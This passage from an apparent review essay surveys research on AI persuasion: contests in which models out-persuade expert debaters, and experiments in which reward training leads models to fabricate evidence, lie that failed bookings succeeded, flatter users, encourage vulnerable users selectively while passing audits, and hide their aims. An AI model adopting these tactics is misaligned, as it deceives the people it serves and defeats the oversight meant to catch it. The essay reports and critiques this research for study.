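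When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. The gap was 3.5 points for right answers and 10.3 for wrong ones. This may be partly because quiz takers working alone already got about 70% of the questions right, which left less room to help them than to mislead them. A second model, DeepSeek v3, beat the same human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers.

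Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by about one point per question after that. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers had stayed confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed Claude less often afterwards. They did not react this way to human persuaders.

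To explain Claude's lead, Liu and colleagues looked at expressions of conviction. Claude used more "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", and quiz takers tended to follow persuaders who used more of them. In a statistical model with five features of the text, maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of the roughly 8-point gap. Claude also wrote more, about 70 words per question compared with 14 for people. The estimated contribution of length was 4.8 points, but it was so uncertain that it could have been zero.

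So length may have mattered more than conviction. Liu and colleagues stress that their analysis was exploratory, that they counted words without regard to context, and that maximizers may be a proxy for something they did not measure. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

### The contests of 2026

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, gave the human persuaders far more help. The study came out in June 2026, and a November revision is titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with human persuaders, AI persuaders or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed something non-political.

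The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes without knowing whether their partner was human, and rated their agreement again. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers instructed all six to rely on facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier experiments with 19 models.

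Four groups of people competed with the models. The first were ordinary online workers. The second were the top performers in a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third were debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy questions and did about eight hours of paid research. The fourth were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In the last three groups, the most persuasive person won £1,000.

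| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI led the human persuaders on all ten questions, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. It also led by 6.0 points in the conversations where the human persuaders reported relying on stories, values or listening more than on facts, so people did not do better by moving away from facts, where the AI was strongest. Each of these leads has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way.

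Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that the human average hid a few people who could beat the AI. In the first two experiments, the best individual had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. This gap is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers' method pulls noisy individual averages towards the group's. A typical debater held only about 18 conversations, which gives that person's average a standard error of nearly 5 points if individual changes have a standard deviation of 20. The unadjusted estimates are better evidence. Three of the 318 were significantly above the AI's, whereas chance would have produced about 16 if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI. The sample could still have missed someone with a very rare talent.

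### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving each of 2,888 participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

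People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, a difference of 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). Most of the difference came from larger gifts, since the AI raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did.

Participants also rated their partner on seven persuasion strategies, and the AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. The biggest difference was in helping people plan when and how to give, followed by building up from small commitments. Neither strategy was in the instruction given to Claude. Claude may have added them unprompted, which would mean that an instruction doesn't fully describe what a model does with it. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who had just given money may have rated everything about their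 partner more highly.

Most of the attitude change did not last. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted everyone, and 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation.

| Persuader | Effect straight after (points) | Effect 5–10 months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

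The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4) is small but probably real. People who had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear probably would not still do so ten months later. The donation effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months, when participants received another £1 and those who had talked to the AI gave about as much as those who had talked to a canvasser.

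### Coaching the debaters

After the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back to study the AI that had beaten them, and 43 returned. Over two four-hour sessions, they could read the instruction the AI had followed, argue with it, and review their own earlier conversations, each marked with how far it had moved the other person. They could also stop at any point in a conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Then they argued the same ten questions again for the same prizes.

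This in effect tests whether the debaters could reproduce the AI's way of arguing. They did change how they argued. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation. That was an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to about 4.6, compared with about 37 for the AI.

After coaching, the debaters' persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval of −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may have had no effect. They had trailed the AI by 6.0 points in the first experiment, before coaching, and even a 2.5-point gain would close less than half of that gap. The table shows a gap of 4.6 points because it uses the AI's average over three experiments, which was lower than its result in the first.

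The description was a few lines of plain English written by people, and models from four companies could follow it well enough to beat every human group on average. The debaters seem to have understood it too, since they changed their replies in the direction it recommends, but they could not change them enough. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. At the debater's pace, a 294-word reply would take more than eight minutes, in a conversation that typically lasted 14. The debaters' failure therefore does not seem to be a sign of an indescribable method, as it would be if the description had left out something important.

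The chat interface put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-generated text, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for an answer. Someone who could paste in paragraphs prepared beforehand might have come closer to matching the AI. Testing a debater with a file of 500 prepared facts would also help separate the effect of the AI's speed from the effects of its writing and its choice of what to say.

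The instruction does not specify which facts to give, and a model might choose them by a rule that no debater could learn from examples in eight hours. Testing this would require measuring how persuasive the AI is when it can include no more facts than a person can.

### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment included such a test, in which Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply, close to the debaters' own message length and reply time. The AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. The difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with an interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

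The slowed AI still made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about five for the coached debaters, but it was no more persuasive. If it had also been choosing its facts by some powerful rule that people could not see, its 12 claims should have persuaded more than the debaters' five. In short messages, the model's skill in choosing and wording facts gave it no advantage over a well-prepared debater.

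Judging from the published effects, the slowed AI was still about 5 points more persuasive than the ordinary online workers, who wrote under the same conditions as the other people. Speed and length therefore do not fully explain the AI's advantage over untrained people, but they could explain its advantage over experts, which is more relevant to whether people can match or describe its method.

The tie has some weaknesses as evidence against a hidden method. The AI might have been worse than the debaters at one thing and better at another that nobody has named, and the two could have cancelled out. A method that needs space, such as an argument built over several paragraphs, would be lost when the messages were shortened. Nobody had trained the models to persuade in 55 words, either, and they followed the limit so loosely that the researchers had to reset the target every day to bring the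 average length close to the debaters'. A model trained on short messages might have done better.

### How much the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI wins because it can fit more fact-checkable claims into a conversation. Across 13 conditions, such as tournament winners or one model at normal speed, the logarithm of the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. In a logarithmic relationship like this, each doubling of the number of claims goes with the same gain in persuasion.

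Averages are easier to fit this closely than individual conversations, because averaging removes most of the differences between people. Only four of the 13 points represent human groups, and those groups also differed in pay, practice and training. The better-prepared groups persuaded more, so preparation might explain their ranking just as well as claims do.

The researchers also did not assign the number of claims at random. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from 37 to 12, but it also shortened its messages by about four fifths and made people wait 92 seconds for each one. Any of these changes could have reduced its effect. Participants' ratings suggest that information mattered most. Ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much participants had learned fell by nearly 12 points, while ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by 6 or 7. When the researchers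 put the numbers of words and claims into the same statistical model, claims also had the stronger association with persuasion. But both kinds of evidence are correlational, and people who wait that long for two sentences may rate the arguments lower for that reason alone.

A more direct check is whether any AI advantage remains among conversations with the same number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a regression of roughly this form:

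attitude afterwards = attitude before + b × log(claims) + c × (1 if the persuader was human, 0 if AI) + other terms

If the number of claims explains the whole gap, c should be zero. Leaving out the slowed AI, they estimated c at −0.9 points, with an interval of −3.0 to 1.1. By this estimate, people were 0.9 points less persuasive than an AI that made as many claims, but the difference could be due to chance. The AI could also have an advantage of up to 3 points that the number of claims does not explain, which would be about half of its lead over the uncoached debaters in the same experiment.

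The debaters averaged 3 to 5 claims and the AI 37, so this estimate relies heavily on the assumption that the logarithmic curve has the right shape in between. With the slowed AI included, c rises to +1.4, with an interval of −0.1 to 3.0. People then look slightly more persuasive than an AI that makes as many claims, and the interval nearly rules out a hidden AI advantage.

A rough calculation from the published averages, which is not in the paper, supports the same conclusion. The AI lost 4.2 points when its claims fell from 37 to 12. If the missing claims caused the whole loss, each doubling of the number of claims adds about 2.6 points. The debaters' increase from 3 claims to 4.6 should then have added about 1.6 points, which is compatible with the 1.0 they gained. But the slowed AI, with 12 claims, should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points, and it only tied with them.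 Either the debaters' claims were better, or they had other strengths, or the AI lost part of the 4.2 points because its messages were short and slow. Under each explanation, something other than the number of claims favoured the debaters over the slowed AI.

Conviction, which Liu and colleagues proposed as an explanation, does not explain the AI's lead in the 2026 contests. The AI used fewer maximizers (words such as "completely") than its human rivals, and adjusting for these words did not reduce its lead.

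Researchers could separate the possible causes by fixing the length and speed of the AI's messages and randomly assigning it to make three, ten or thirty claims. They could also fix the number of claims and randomize whether the model or a human debater selects them. If the model's selections persuaded more people and nobody could say how they differed from the debater's, that would be a reason to suspect that the model was persuading in a way people cannot describe.

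In the contests, Hackenburg and colleagues gave every persuading model a strategy that people had already named, and they did not train any of the models on how participants reacted. If a model had used an unnamed method, it could have shown up only as a persuasive effect that the named strategies did not explain. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a describable method can beat experts, but much weaker evidence about what methods a model would find on its own. Outsiders can do little to search the conversations for such methods, because the researchers released only 24 transcripts. They withheld the rest because, they explain, transcripts labelled with their effects could help someone train a persuasive model.

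### Outside the experiment

All these conversations were in writing, between strangers, and the researchers paid the participants. A canvasser who relies on voice and eye contact can use neither in a text chat, and a friend or family doctor may have a kind of influence that neither a debater nor a chatbot has. The stakes were also small. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the donation result is less impressive than it sounds, because people may decide quite differently about a fraction of a pound than about a real gift.

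Other critics accept the results but question how often an AI will get 14 minutes of anyone's attention. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, says that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that sent chatbot messages to voters and got replies from 1.7% of them. Even if everyone who replied had moved by the 12.9 points measured in the experiments, the average shift across all the voters contacted would have been about 0.2 points.

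Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in those elections, and that polls in key races underestimated the Democrats. This is weaker evidence, because advertisements are not conversations and many other things can make polls wrong.

Linch describes an experiment outside the laboratory in which researchers in Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. The AI accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's human users. They also lied freely, and one claimed to be a victim of rape. The forum's users, like paid participants, have already agreed to listen, so the result does not answer the objection about attention. Inventing a personal history to gain authority is also a method that people can easily describe.

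A bank's savings chatbot would get attention more easily than a political campaign, because customers open the app with their own questions. Customers would also have more than £1 at stake.

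## What models learn when they are rewarded for changing minds or pleasing users

In the contests with human experts, the researchers told each model which strategy to use. Other researchers have let the model choose and rewarded it when a listener's belief changed or a user approved. The models mostly learned familiar tactics such as lying, distorting evidence and flattering people.

A model rewarded for changing beliefs gets as much reward for a trick as for a sound argument that moves the listener equally far. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by distinguishing whether an answer is correct, whether a person thinks it is correct, and the score it gets in training. People judge quickly and overlook subtle errors, so they may approve of a wrong answer. The training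 score usually comes from a reward model, which copies their mistakes. Training raises the score, but it raises correctness only if being correct is an easy way to score well. The problem is harder for persuasion because many questions have no correct answer to check, and nobody has an easy way to score whether a person was given reasons they could weigh.

### A prosecutor rewarded for belief

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, chose a setting in which invented evidence is easy to spot. They used 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each trial comes with a fixed list of evidence. A small language model plays the prosecutor and sees the list. A larger one plays the juror and sees only a summary of the case and what the prosecutor writes. Training has three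 steps:

1. The prosecutor argues for conviction in three rounds. After each round, the juror replies and gives its probability that the defendant is guilty.
2. The prosecutor receives the reward r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f, where μ₀ is the juror's probability at the start, μ₃ is its probability after the third round, and f is a score for writing in the right format.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the prosecutor. The researchers ran 100 training steps on 1,121 of the trials and kept the other 100 for testing.

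The reward does not depend on the truth, although the prompt told the prosecutor to be honest. In some runs the juror started undecided, at 0.5. In others it was stubborn, starting at 0.1 with instructions to demand overwhelming proof. The table gives results for the stubborn juror.

| Measure | Before training | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift, prosecutor with 4 billion parameters | 0.49 | 0.86 |
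| Belief shift, prosecutor with 8 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per trial | about 1 | more than 6 |

A shift of 0.86 takes the stubborn juror from 10% to 96% sure of guilt. By the end of training, the smaller prosecutor invented evidence in nearly every trial before this juror and in 73% of trials before the undecided one. It also more often distorted real evidence and told the juror what probability to hold. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, it invented a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a public house.

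Wei and colleagues also tested the models in two roles they had not been trained for, a seller persuading a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient. Both models trained as prosecutors invented substantially more facts in these roles than they had before training, and the larger one invented more than twice as many.

But the set-up made lying unusually effective, because the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was "always true" and had no way to check it. A juror who believes that and then hears of a signed confession is right to convict. By contrast, a bank customer can look up the withdrawal penalty, and a human juror would question a surveillance video in a trial from before the First World War.

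### Which tactics paid

Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 transcripts in which the two models argued under various instructions, to find out what the reward favoured. A third model labelled each transcript for 42 strategies, 31 classed as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. The researchers then controlled for the instructions, the model and the strength of the case, and calculated how strongly each strategy was associated with the juror's final belief.

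Misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly correlated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. Logical argument and anchoring (offering an early figure as a reference point) also correlated with larger shifts. Honest methods therefore worked too, but the reward did not favor them over dishonest ones. The untrained models already invented about one claim per trial, so training had plenty of fabrication to reinforce.

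Some of the correlations may arise because the juror's belief affects what the prosecutor says, rather than the reverse. In one forgery trial, the juror's estimate of the probability of guilt had reached 92% before the prosecutor announced that it was "now 98% or higher". A prosecutor may start dictating the verdict because it can see that the juror already agrees.

The researchers also tested whether the prosecutor could identify its own fabrications. They took 100 fabricated claims from each of three points in training and asked the versions of the prosecutor from those points whether the claims were true. They asked either during the trial, with the model still in its role, or outside it, and provided the evidence list in both cases.

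As training went on, the prosecutor judged more of the same false claims to be true, and it made more mistakes in its role than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that it invents some claims because it fails to recognise that they are invented. Those claims would not count as deception, although they mislead the juror just as much. The test cannot fully distinguish this failure from deception, because a model that has learned to stand by its story would also call the false claims true.

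### Pleasing users

User approval is easier to collect than evidence of a changed belief, but training on it causes similar problems. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model from Meta on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it agreed, so it learned to encourage them.

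Few real people would reward a therapist for harmful encouragement, so the researchers reran the therapy setting so that only 2% of users responded well to it. The model learned to recognise those users from their background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This policy earned the most reward because each group approved of the responses it got.

Such a model is hard to detect. An auditor who read 20 randomly chosen conversations would have a 67% chance of seeing none that involved a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

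Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to behave this way, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist but doesn't measure how many there are. A later case suggests that ratings from real users can have a related effect. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as explaining that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal.

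A model can learn to predict real users' reactions very well. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will click a "love" button. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate. The researchers warn that, if used alone, the reward model would mainly reward a positive tone, which people can easily describe.

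### Convincing human evaluators

In the experiments described so far, researchers who trained a model to please or persuade used simulated listeners, but Wen and colleagues tested their models on people. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then gave 45 evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct.

Evaluators approved more of the models' outputs after training, but those outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose from 30% to 48%. For wrong answers to questions about passages, the share rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. The programming model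 wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests evaluators tried.

These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that major bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and Carroll co-led the study of simulated user feedback. A commenter on the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that Wen defends the set-up as realistic. Until someone repeats the other experiments with corrected code, the figures are weak evidence about how ordinary training affects people's judgement.

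### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the winning message. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

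The reported increases in dishonesty sound dramatic, but some of them are small in absolute terms. Each test set had 1,024 items, so the percentages convert into numbers of messages:

| Model and task | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, selling products | 5.9 | 23 (2.3%) | 27 (2.6%) |
| Qwen, social media posts | 7.5 | 17 (1.7%) | 49 (4.8%) |
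| Llama, social media posts | 2.4 | 80 (7.8%) | 57 (5.5%) |

The first row shows the 14% rise in deceptive marketing that El and Zou highlight, which amounts to about three or four sales pitches. The second shows a much more substantial change, a 189% rise in disinformation. In the third, the model became more popular and more accurate. When the researchers described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by biography, misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaigns still rose on average, but disinformation in campaigns did not.

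In the sales test, the win rate rose by 5.9 percentage points, while misleading pitches became only 0.3 points more common. Even if every extra misleading pitch had won a contest that an honest one would have lost, that would explain only 0.3 points of the gain. El and Zou did not identify the cause of the remaining gain, which is at least 5.6 points. Livelier writing is a likely explanation. They also suggest that a simulated audience may prefer text in its own style.

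Style alone may not explain the gain, because it carried over to people. Human participants who saw pairs of descriptions preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), nearly the same as its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience. This is some of the best evidence that practising on simulated people can make a model more persuasive to real ones. However, it covers only one model and one task, and participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy.

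### How far simulated people resemble real ones

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgements of arguments with records of whether the arguments had persuaded people. All the models' judgements agreed only slightly with the records. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and too little to novelty and emotional engagement.

A chatbot trained on listeners with these errors might learn to cite authorities that don't persuade customers. It might also never learn a method that works through novelty or emotion, because the listeners would not react to it. The second problem matters more in the search for methods people cannot describe, since a method nobody has seen before may well depend on novelty.

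Models also differ in what persuades them and how easily. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried 11 named strategies for convincing models of false claims. Appeals to scarcity worked well on Llama, while fluent wording worked particularly well on GPT-4o. Research covered by *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade. Some models are too easily persuaded to be good stand-ins for people. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) cites work in which persistent pressure got models to assert that the Earth is flat.

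In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small persuader against one simulated listener, and it also became more persuasive with other listener models. They also asked 45 people to read conversations between models. These readers found the listener's changes of belief broadly reasonable, but they might not have been persuaded themselves.

Better simulations may narrow the gap. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the source of the Old Bailey trials, trains simulated listeners to follow rules of belief change drawn from psychology. These listeners reproduced some realistic human patterns. More accurate listeners would make experiments more informative, but would also give a persuader better practice.

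### Preventing manipulation during training

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to keep the prosecutor honest. Before training, telling it which strategies were forbidden reduced their use by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Fine-tuning on 614 clean examples reduced their use further. Both effects faded once the model was rewarded for changing beliefs. In one trial, the prosecutor listed the forbidden strategies in its private reasoning and said it would avoid them, then invented a threatening letter.

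Training the model to detect fabrications did not help much either. It became almost perfect at detecting them but kept using misaligned strategies about as often as before.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy, from a list of 11, that a model judge found in a trial. The stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so three misaligned strategies would cancel the largest possible gain. After 200 steps, the penalty had cut the number of misaligned strategies per trial by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. When the models first learned from clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, the reductions were 72% and 61%. Coercive strategies fell more than distortions of the evidence.

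Training the models to be honest reduced their gains in persuasion. With the penalty alone, the juror's belief shift grew by 27% and 26% for the two models during training, compared with about 76% and 132% under the original reward and a simpler prompt. Adding the clean examples recovered some of the difference, especially for the larger model. In the stolen clothes case, the penalised prosecutor argued from the real evidence and still raised the stubborn juror's belief to 82% after two rounds.

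How well the penalty prevents manipulation depends on which strategies it covers. The 31 strategies it doesn't penalize include appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure, and cues that influence people unconsciously. Many uses of these would be manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. For example, a savings chatbot trained with this penalty could still appeal to customers' guilt by telling them that a good parent would have put the money away long ago.

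Filtering training data can also push a model towards tactics that the filter misses. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

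### What a fixed list leaves out

Every tactic these researchers reported, including talking someone out of a trip, is easy to describe. That is weak evidence that models don't learn indescribable ones, because the researchers mostly looked for tactics they could already name. Wei and colleagues audited the prosecutor against their list of 42 strategies, which they say is not exhaustive. If the prosecutor had also learned a tactic with no name, the audit would have recorded only the named strategies that appeared alongside it.

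Training this short is also unlikely to produce anything very strange. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does occasionally, and these models had learned to write from human text, which is full of lies and flattery. As long as an invented confession earns nearly the maximum reward, subtler tactics can add little. Penalising the familiar tricks gives an advantage to effective tactics that the judge does not recognise, because they escape the penalty.

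The prosecutor penalised for using forbidden strategies would therefore be a better place to look for persuasion that people cannot describe than the one that invents surveillance videos. It became more persuasive while using fewer of those strategies, and Wei and colleagues do not say how much of that gain came from the permitted ones. Analysts could run the reproduction test on it by giving the untrained model a description of the changes and checking whether it then becomes equally persuasive, first with the simulated juror and then with people.

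## Whether people notice that they are being influenced

A bank customer who has just agreed to lock up her savings may have missed any of four things: that she was talking to an AI, that it had an aim, which tactics it used, and that her opinion had changed. For example, she may know that the chatbot is software and still think it is a neutral adviser.

### Whether the partner is an AI

Knowing that an AI wrote a message seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Most readers believed the labels. Of those told nothing,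 39% guessed that the author was human, 31% guessed an AI, and the others were unsure.

The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The gain was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could be due to chance (the interval runs from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 larger). The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. The experiment could have missed an effect of a point or two. Older readers seemed to react worse to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points. The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, and Gallegos and colleagues expect a label would weaken a message more if it tried to sound personal.

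Other experiments have found mixed effects when people believe an AI wrote a message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) covers one in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them, although people's opinions of an argument are a poor predictor of how much it changes their minds. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes others in which people were more willing to listen to the opposing side when they thought the message came from an AI.

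When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages in the 2026 contests with expert persuaders, its rating for seeming human rose by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, but it became less persuasive.

### Whether the partner has an aim

People are bad at noticing when a chatbot is influencing them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

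| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the failures. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, but the books they named were the right ones 80% of the time. When the chatbot hid its aim, 14.6% reported bias. Some of them were probably guessing, because the published scores imply that about 10% also reported bias when the chatbot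 only listed the sponsored books first.

The low score in the labelled condition is odd, since those participants could read the word "Sponsored" next to the books. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some may have thought that a promotion announced in advance did not count as bias. The labels lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The book was free and the sponsored ones were no worse than the others, so participants had little reason to resist. People might pay more attention to a label on a savings account that would lock up their money for five years.

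### Whether hidden influence is stronger

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether influence is strongest when people don't notice it and so can't resist it. They studied this in conditions close to everyday use. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three American states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for another eight weeks.

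One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, people in one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
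|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support in an imagined vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Rise in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade" (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The hidden campaign persuaded people about a tenth as much as one open conversation did, and aroused roughly a tenth as much suspicion. People in the hidden group were slightly less willing to keep using the service or recommend it, although they said they trusted it as much as the control group did.

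The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the persuasion, because the two groups saw very different amounts of argument. Four in ten people in the hidden group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. When the chatbot brought it up, the relevant sentences typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People averaged two or three of these mentions, so over eight weeks they read perhaps 100 to 160 words on the subject.

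Velez and colleagues also estimate that, among people whose chats offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, receiving the hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.14 standard deviations. That is about two fifths of the open conversation's effect, from about a quarter of the words. The hidden argument may therefore have been as persuasive per word as the open one, but its effect soon faded. The researchers warn against reading the estimate as causal. There is also evidence against the idea that people simply needed more exposure. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings later received more than twice as many hidden arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

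In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to favour social media or to give a balanced view. The slant shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. So a chatbot with an undisclosed aim can have a moderate effect on people's opinions if they spend a whole conversation on the relevant subject.

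The book experiment gives a fairer comparison, because every participant was there to discuss books. Telling the chatbot to hide its aim still roughly halved its effect, from 41 points above chance to 21. To avoid looking pushy, it tailored fewer recommendations to the reader and neglected the other books less obviously.

Hiding an aim does make persuasion more effective if the conversation stays the same. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model told to change their views. Some first read a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. The warning reduced attitude change by 48% (interval 37% to 60%), so the views of people who do not suspect an aim may change about twice as much as those of people who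 do.

These results are consistent if hiding the attempt to persuade makes each argument more effective but forces the persuader to give up many of its best ones. A method that worked well without looking like persuasion would avoid that loss, and training on human reactions might conceivably find one. Neither experiment tested this, because both gave ordinary models written instructions instead of training them to persuade without being noticed.

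### The record of subliminal influence

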